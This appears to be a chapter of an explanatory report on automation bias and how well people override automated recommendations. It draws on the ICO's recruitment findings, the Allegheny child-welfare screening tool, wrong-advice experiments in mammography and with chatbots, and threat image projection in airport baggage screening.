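In recruitment, the quality of a single manager's reviews can vary. *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) presents findings by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of these employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

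The ICO's case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates. A successful candidate in the same process may have received a proper review.

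The ICO gives no override rates, but its case study shows how an overall rate could mislead. Suppose a tool rates 600 candidates red and 400 green. A manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 80 of them, but rejects all 600 red candidates at a glance. The overall override rate is 8% (80 out of 1,000), which is within the guides' acceptable band, but the rate for red candidates is zero. Separate override rates and review times for each rating would show that the manager barely reviews the red candidates.

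Some employers do not claim that a person reviews rejections. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to compare real decisions with a record of which recommendations had been wrong.

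In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-welfare hotline. Staff decide which reports of possible neglect or maltreatment, called referrals, to send for investigation. The tool uses government records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another referral, and it gives a score from 1 to 20. At the time, staff saw the highest score for any child in the referral. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

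The fault made some database queries return zero instead of real information, such as a count of past events. Staff therefore saw wrong scores for some referrals without knowing about the fault. The county later recalculated the scores with the correct data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the corrected scores and with the decisions staff made. They left out cases in which staff had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals to analyse.

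The researchers first checked whether the tool had affected decisions. The share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45%, but the choice of referrals changed. Among those whose corrected score reached the mandatory level, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

Staff overrode 34% of the mandatory labels by not investigating the referral, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. For labels that were wrong according to the corrected score, the override rate, or deferral resistance, was 43%.

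De-Arteaga and colleagues do not give the false rejection rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Staff investigated 71% of all referrals whose corrected score reached the mandatory level, and this share hardly varied with the score they saw. If it also held for the correctly labelled referrals, the false rejection rate was about 29% and d′ about 0.4. By this estimate, staff were only modestly able to tell wrong labels from right ones. The 34% override rate would have exceeded the guides' upper limit, but would not have shown how well staff made this distinction.

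The difference was larger where the fault had made a score too low. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the investigated referrals whose shown score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff seem to have found signs of need that the shown score did not reflect.

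Staff did less to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the top range, they investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores. This may be partly because staff could still open the county's database and find a family history that the tool had counted as zero, whereas an inflated score might leave no such clue.

#### How much the fault can show

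The study is stronger evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because trained staff were making real decisions about children and did not know that anything was wrong. It doesn't show that they noticed errors in the scores, because a worker who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the understated referrals. The call and the family's records contain much of the information behind the corrected score. The change in decisions after August 2016 suggests that staff did use the tool, so they probably combined the score with their own judgment of the case. To measure how much each score influenced them, De-Arteaga and colleagues would have needed comparable referrals with the score hidden.

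The corrected score is also an imperfect standard, because it is only a better calculation of the same prediction, and a child with a low corrected score may still be in danger. Some differences between the two scores came from later changes to the case file rather than from the fault, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. Staff could not have caught an "error" that depended on information nobody had yet, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

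Working conditions may have helped too. Staff had access to the original records and time to inspect them, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well.

### What later field studies found

Cheng and Chouldechova took up that question with data on 76 hotline workers. Using regression to account for differences between cases, they again found that staff compensated for understated scores and treated overstated ones much like correct ones. They found no evidence that experience made staff better at compensating. The comparison included only 11 senior workers, who had screened calls before the tool's introduction, and 16 regular workers who started afterwards, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The newer workers' decisions did, however, follow the scores more closely than the senior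 workers' did. Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they could study patterns in the decisions but not their quality.

Findings about whether overrides improve accuracy can change with the data. A research team first reported that the Allegheny tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. After the county supplied a corrected dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the tool alone would have been 2 points less accurate. They withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better.

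The finding on race held after the correction. If the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children in the referrals where staff had a choice, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool reduced that gap to 7.1 points by departing from its scores.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared staff using the tool with staff before its introduction. They found that the tool reduced the Black–White gap in investigations, initially about 11 points, by 3.3 points. The effect was concentrated among high-risk referrals, where investigation is the default and staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to decline it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

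The two results on race are compatible because they use different baselines. Decisions that staff make with the tool may show less racial disparity than either the tool's scores alone or staff's decisions without it. This makes it hard to say whether Allegheny should aim for more overrides or fewer. Making overrides harder for high-risk referrals may have made decisions more equal, but abolishing overrides would probably have made them less equal.

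*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681, that gives better evidence about children's welfare. Teams of social workers could consult a similar risk score for a random selection of reported families, and they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change and teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. A manager who measured success by how often teams agreed with the score would therefore have seen little sign of the benefit.

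Grimon and Mills could offer a partial explanation because the teams took notes on every referral as they discussed it. The notes suggest that the score directed the teams' attention to information it did not include, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. Notes like these cover acceptances as well as overrides, unlike a form that asks for reasons only after an override.

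### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

An organisation can often find out whether a decision was right only if the operator decided one way, as with the lender and its declined applicants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The hotline has the same difficulty. An investigation may reveal whether a family needed help. If staff decide not to investigate, the county may never find out, whether staff overrode a recommendation to investigate or accepted one not to. The service outcomes that De-Arteaga and colleagues used exist only for referrals that staff chose to investigate.

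Suppose a tool advises against investigating 700 referrals. Staff accept the advice in 600 cases and investigate the other 100, of which 30 turn out to need services. If $x$ of the 600 uninvestigated families also needed services, then

$$\text{deferral resistance}=\frac{30}{30+x}.$$

The records don't narrow $x$ to a useful range, so deferral resistance could be anywhere from about 5%, if all of the 600 needed help, to 100%, if none did.

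The agency could investigate a random 60 of the 600. If three of those families needed services, the estimate for $x$ would be 30 and deferral resistance would be 50%. But the 95% interval for three out of 60 would put deferral resistance anywhere from about 27% to 74%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would require intrusive visits to many families that staff had seen no reason to investigate.

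An easier approach is to use a stand-in for the missing outcome. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months. This makes every decision measurable, but it misses harm that nobody reports and counts an unfounded second report as a sign of error.

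Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome used to judge it. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home, and removal normally follows an investigation. If a supervisor wrongly overrides a recommendation to investigate, the child is likely to stay at home for the time being, so the override may look correct. Stapleton and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust comparisons of the tool's accuracy with that of staff.

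Grimon and Mills avoided much of the problem by linking child-welfare files to statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Hospital records miss neglect that never leads to an admission, but they miss it in both investigated and uninvestigated families. Few hotline workers receive comparable information. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or screened out, so they had little chance to find out which of their judgements had been mistaken.

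## Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice

Override records rarely include the correct answers, but an experimenter can use cases with known answers and decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong. In several of these experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were on their own, and one of them tested specialists with many years of experience. It is less clear how far the figures apply to ordinary work, because participants usually see far more errors than an operator would and have much less at stake.

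### How the experiment works

The experimenter first collects cases with settled answers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten breast-screening specialists on mammograms whose correct readings came from pathology or three years of follow-up. Requiring settled answers can exclude the ambiguous cases in which an operator's judgement matters most.

The next choice is the AI's error rate. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would make about one error in 60 cases, too few to measure anything, so experimenters normally use a much higher rate. They also have to decide what to tell participants about it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told participants that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

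Researchers can invent the wrong recommendations or use ones that a real AI produced. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with results from a sham AI, and made 12 of the results wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a real chatbot hidden instructions to answer some questions incorrectly. Taib and colleagues used a commercial product and included many cases that it had got wrong.

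An experimenter who invents the errors can randomly give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same case. Any difference in their answers then can't come from the difficulty of the case. Errors that an AI actually made are more realistic, but they may occur in cases that people also find hard.

People also make mistakes without bad advice, so the experimenter needs to know how they perform without the AI. Randomly assigning some people to work without it gives a fair comparison. Testing the same people both ways avoids differences in skill between groups, but they may remember the cases or change their habits between sessions.

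Experimenters can also ask participants to answer before they see the advice. Pesapane and colleagues tested both orders in a simulation with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms (*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*). According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed manipulated advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before deciding, and revised their decision under the AI's influence in 61 of 180 when they decided first. Some of the 65 errors might have happened without the AI, whereas the 61 revisions were responses to its advice. Answering first therefore seems to have given these radiologists little protection.

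Finally, the experimenter scores how often people reject right advice (the false rejection rate) and how often they reject wrong advice (deferral resistance). If a question has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may still answer incorrectly. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, gave the right answer instead 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

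### From flight simulators to mammograms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which participants flew a simulated flight with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom relied on instruments alone. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it performed better.

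The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable, so anyone who received wrong advice had a perfect way to check it. Participants who followed the computer against the instruments had no good reason to think it was the more accurate source. Few operators outside a laboratory have such a check. For example, a benefits reviewer's file can be incomplete, and a mammogram can be hard to read.

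*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, et al., 2023) applied the design to trained professionals in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a purported AI system. All ten suggestions in the opening training set were correct, but 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
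|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a test without planted errors would have missed this difference. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

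The right-hand column gives a minimum for deferral resistance, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without the AI, so some of the wrong ratings may be mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

### Missing prompts and false prompts

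Taib and colleagues, who published their full results in Radiology in July 2026, measured how readers performed without AI as well as with it. Their ten readers worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The system displayed a prompt for any region that scored 10 or more.

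The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. It missed a cancer in 14 of them (a false negative) and marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer in the other 14 (a false positive). It was right about 26 cancers and six normal cases. The next table gives the median reader's sensitivity, which is the share of cancers detected, and specificity, which is the share of normal cases correctly cleared.

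| Cases in which the AI was wrong | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal cases that the AI marked | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

The AI's missing prompts and false prompts had very different effects on readers. Taib and colleagues could see this only because they also tested readers without the AI. With the AI, the median reader rejected 39% of each kind of error, so the AI-assisted readings alone would have made the two kinds look equally misleading.

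When the AI missed a cancer, readers made the same mistake in about 61% of cases, up from 29% without its help, an increase of 32 percentage points. When the AI wrongly flagged a normal case, readers also suspected cancer about 61% of the time, but they had done so 79% of the time when working alone, so the error rate fell by 18 points. Both changes are approximate because they are differences between medians.

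A false alarm from an AI could make readers less likely to raise one themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they worked without the AI. Only two did so when they could see the AI's three prompts, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may have taken these low scores as reassurance that the region was probably harmless. If so, they were partly following the AI when they appeared to reject it.

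The order of the readings could also explain the results. Everyone worked without AI first, and in the second round readers suspected cancer less often in both groups of cases. If they had become more reluctant to call a mammogram suspicious, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen even if the AI had no effect. Taib and colleagues could have controlled for this by having half of the readers start with the AI.

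#### What the eye-tracking showed

Cameras recorded readers' fixations, the moments when their gaze rested on part of an image. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the normal cases that the AI had marked, their fixations lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports that the shorter fixations occurred on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports that they occurred on the normal cases that the AI had marked.

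Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This suggests that readers were not merely more reluctant or less careful in the second round, since that should have changed their gaze in the other cases too.

The changes in gaze were small, though. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers, while the median reader's detection rate fell by nearly half. Less searching may not explain the whole drop. A reader can also look straight at a cancer and dismiss it, because an uncertain shadow seems less worrying when the AI hasn't flagged it.

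#### Why a missing prompt may mislead more

When the AI gives a false prompt, the reader can compare the marked region with the other breast or another view and decide whether the AI is right. When the AI misses a cancer, no mark shows the reader where to look, so the reader must search the whole image unaided to find the mistake. Following the AI in that situation is called an error of omission.

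AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a separate eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but it risks leading radiologists to miss a cancer the AI has not marked.

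Ordinary screening also gives radiologists good reason to trust the AI when it marks nothing. Suppose 1,000 women are screened, eight have cancer, and the AI marks seven of those eight along with 93 healthy women. Then 93 of its 100 alarms are false, but only one of its 900 clear results is wrong. A radiologist who works with this system will often see false alarms and almost never see a missed cancer, and will reasonably become sceptical of the alarms but not of the clear results.

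In Taib and colleagues' test set, by contrast, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 20 cases where it found none, so a habit that works well in a clinic would have served the readers badly. The habit may still do harm in a clinic, because the women whose cancers the AI misses are the ones who need an independent reading.

False prompts can still mislead people. When Dratsch and colleagues' AI suggested a BI-RADS category that was too high, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. Most of Taib and colleagues' readers were highly experienced, which may partly explain why they handled false prompts so well.

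### Wrong answers from language models

Unlike a system that marks images, a chatbot can explain its answer in fluent prose, and its user often decides whether to ask for advice.

#### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result.

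The participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each question, the chatbot was randomly assigned to either give the right answer or defend the intuitive wrong one. Participants with the chatbot could consult it as much as they liked and write any answer they chose.

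People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Deferral resistance was therefore 20.2%, the false rejection rate was 7.3%, and d′ was about 0.6.

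The 79.8% figure includes many people who would have given the same wrong answer alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the questions, including the many that people answered without opening the chat. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share who consulted it). So the chatbot may have caused about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people copied.

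Shaw and Nave nevertheless count every case where a participant followed the chatbot's wrong answer as surrender, and every successful override as offloading. This classifies responses by their outcome, regardless of the thinking behind them. Someone who reached the wrong answer "10 cents" unaided, then asked the chatbot to confirm it, would be counted as surrendering along with someone who never read the question, even though the first person had not surrendered anything.

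The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet having access to it still raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. The error rate at which the AI stops helping follows from the gain when it is right and the loss when it is wrong:

$$\text{break-even error rate}=\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}}=\frac{25.2}{25.2+14.3}\approx 64\%.$$

This assumes that people would treat the advice the same way at any error rate. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers.

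#### When people can decline to answer

Most wrong-advice experiments make participants choose an answer, but at work, an operator who is unsure can often ask for more information or refer the case to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested a similar alternative to choosing an answer.

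In one study, participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen because the study's language model almost always got them wrong. In one of its experiments, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could request advice declined 3%.

In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as recommendations do in many offices, and the option to decline a question was always on the screen. The share of questions that participants declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, the share still fell from 39% to 7%.

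In the experiment that measured confidence, participants without AI or payment gave correct answers 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Those with AI were correct 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. These results suggest that wrong advice could reduce referrals in the cases that need them, if operators refer cases to a colleague only when they feel unsure.

Since nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether participants could distinguish good advice from bad.

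#### Checking an answer online

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and a way to check the AI's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and asked each of them 48 questions over several weeks about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 answered 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and none of these errors were planted.

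Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4. They finished with 73% of the answers right, and the others with 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%.

Participants' confidence moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average, they were still more confident in its wrong answers after doing the research than before. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

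In a single case, that reasoning can be sound. If a search might have exposed a mistake and did not, the answer is somewhat more likely to be right. Suppose a participant gives the AI a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes one in five of its errors. After a search that finds nothing wrong, the chance should rise to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times 0.8}\approx 79\%.$$

When the search does expose an error, confidence should drop to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. Instead it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to a search that found nothing, or misread what they found.

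Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Lack of expertise probably contributed. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An experienced lawyer checking a point of contract law might have done better.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the study's factual questions themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy raises accuracy, but people catch only the errors they already know enough to recognize. If a better model no longer makes those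 errors, the same person will reject a smaller share of the ones that remain.

### How much carries over to real work

Experimenters need errors to measure, so they supply many of them.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 (13%) |
| Recchia and colleagues | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, main set | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) |
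| Shaw and Nave | About half |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all |

A high error rate does not by itself invalidate deferral resistance, which is calculated only from the wrong recommendations, but it gives a misleading impression of the AI's overall effect. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection of those ten falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' test. Readers would then detect about three fewer cancers per 100. They would more than make up for this if the AI raised their detection of the other 90 by four percentage points.

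*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which general radiologists detected significantly more cancers with an AI-supported workflow. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' findings, since an AI can help most patients and still make its own mistakes harder to catch. Cancer is also much rarer in ordinary screening than in a test set where 40 of the 60 women have it, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

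Frequent errors might also make participants warier, so that they resist wrong advice more in the laboratory than they would at work. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that this depends on whether participants find out about the errors. Without feedback, participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

#### Low stakes

Participants in these experiments usually lose nothing by copying a wrong answer. In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for $20 and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with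 about 0.3 in the control group.

Money alone seems to have a smaller effect. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered gains and losses of ten cents and reminded participants of them before every question, people requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but immediate feedback may explain much of Shaw and Nave's larger effect. Many real operators, like the screeners in Allegheny County, face high stakes but get no immediate feedback.

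Payments for accuracy also imitate only the pressure to be right. They leave out the pressure from managers who dislike overrides.

#### People who are new to the tool

Taib and colleagues' readers had long experience of mammograms but limited exposure to the AI, and Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had only ten practice cases with theirs. Regular users might do better if the AI makes systematic errors they can learn to recognise, or worse if they come to think, after months of good advice, that checking is a waste of time. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which happens.

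#### The first failure after a long run of correct advice

After a long run of correct output, operators are more likely to miss an automated aid's first error than its later errors. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. Once operators notice an error, they start checking more carefully.

Most of the experiments above provide little evidence about this effect because their errors come too close together. Taib and colleagues' test set had roughly one error for every two mammograms. An operator who handles 20 cases a day with an AI that is wrong once in 200 would go ten working days between errors on average. Without feedback, the operator might not notice any of the errors, and each new one would then follow what felt like an unbroken run of good advice.

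An average over many planted errors can also hide how people responded to the first one. Suppose everyone in an experiment misses the first error, becomes suspicious and then catches 70% of the next 13. Deferral resistance over all 14 errors would be 65%, although nobody caught the first error, which best resembled those in real work.

Testing for the first-failure effect takes many participants because each person has only one first failure. If three of ten participants catch the failure, the 95% interval for deferral resistance runs from about 11% to 60%. In its experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic tested more than a thousand people with one dangerous command each. People who saw the command later in a session refused it less often, as the first-failure effect predicts, but fatigue could also explain the decline.

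A better design would randomly vary when the wrong recommendation appears, perhaps after 5, 50 or 500 correct ones, and keep the case the same. Another group would work for the same length of time without the AI before reaching that case. If the unaided group also missed it more often late in the session, tiredness would be part of the explanation. Any further decline among people using the AI would more probably come from their growing reliance on it.

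In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. This could show that the AI had got worse, but it would not test whether the radiologists using it would have noticed.

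## Known-answer cases hidden in real work

Calibration injection hides known-answer cases in real work, so it tests operators under their usual deadlines and managers, which laboratory experiments leave out. Few organisations have published results for AI-assisted work, but airports have hidden fictional weapons among real baggage for more than 20 years. Their records show how many hidden cases a tester needs and what can make the scores misleading.

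### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags need a closer search. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up, so screeners get little practice at finding them and managers have little to judge screeners by. To help with both problems, threat image projection software superimposes pre-recorded X-rays of weapons on the images of real bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says these weapons are usually added to about 1–4% of images. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the UK's regulated scheme for over 20 years.

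A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional item, since the passenger may still be carrying a real one. If it was not, staff inspect the bag itself. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a screener who fails to respond in time sees a message that they missed a projected threat. The system records every response, and the screener's hit rate is the share of fictional threats they detected.

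These scores can affect people's jobs. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

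Threat image projection tests whether people can detect a threat, not whether they can resist wrong advice from an AI. At the airport that supplied the best data, the X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners had no recommendation to resist. A screener with an excellent hit rate there might still clear a suspicious bag if a machine had marked it as safe. The method of hiding cases and the statistics for interpreting the responses do carry over to AI-assisted review.

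### How many hidden cases a score needs

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of cabin-baggage screening at one European airport. The software projected a threat onto 2.9% of the images, and 728 screeners responded to 1,199,838 of these projected threats.

A score is reliable if the same person would get a similar one on a different set of cases. Screeners' scores differ partly because some screeners are better at the task, and partly because some had easier images or better luck. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people:

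$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores}+\text{error variance}}$$

Nobody can observe a true score directly. Buser and colleagues therefore split each screener's responses into two random halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two agreed across all the screeners. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the difference. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

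$$r_2=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

The airport's data followed the formula closely. As long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for a first impression of someone or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

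If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, the formula gives about 171 cases for a reliability of 0.8 and about 386 for 0.9. Screeners check bags fast enough to reach these numbers. The average screener in the study saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which implies about 12,000 images if 2.9% contained a projected threat. An operator who reviews 40 benefit claims a day, 2% of them injected, sees 0.8 injected cases a day and needs 125 working days to reach 100. Reaching 386 would take 482 working days, or about two years, and the vendor may have replaced the AI by then.

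The figure of 100 also depends on how much people differ. At the airport, the number of projected threats needed per screener doubled between the first and the last half-year.

| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Reliability fell over the four years even though measurement error also fell, because the average hit rate rose and the screeners' scores bunched together near the top (a ceiling effect). If everyone catches 95% of the projected threats, it is hard to distinguish the best screener from the worst. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at detecting threats or had come to know the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

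Operators who review AI recommendations may differ from one another more than screeners do. Suppose they reject 60% of injected errors on average, and each response is an independent draw. If their true rejection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 23 injected errors per person are enough for a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, about 220 are needed. An organisation cannot know which figure applies until it runs a pilot and calculates the reliability from its own data.

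Measuring a whole team is much quicker than ranking its members. Fifty operators each handling 40 cases a day would produce 500 responses to injected errors in 13 working days. If they rejected 60% of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the team's rejection rate would be about 56% to 64%, which is precise enough for a manager to judge whether the safeguard works.

### Whether the scores predict real detection

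A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A test is valid to the extent that it measures what the tester wants to know, which at an airport is how well screeners find real weapons. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results with the projection scores. They give the number of covert tests as 1,184 in their abstract and 1,194 in their methods section.

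Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher projection hit rates passed more of them. A hit rate one standard deviation above average was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing, after adjustment for test difficulty, item type, checkpoint and machine. If a screener with an average hit rate had a 79% chance of passing, one with that higher hit rate would have about an 85% chance.

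This is decent evidence that the projected threats measure something real, but the scores weren't strictly predictions. They came from the six months on either side of each covert test, so some of the responses happened after the test. Earlier findings were also mixed. Buser and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Mitroff and others that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

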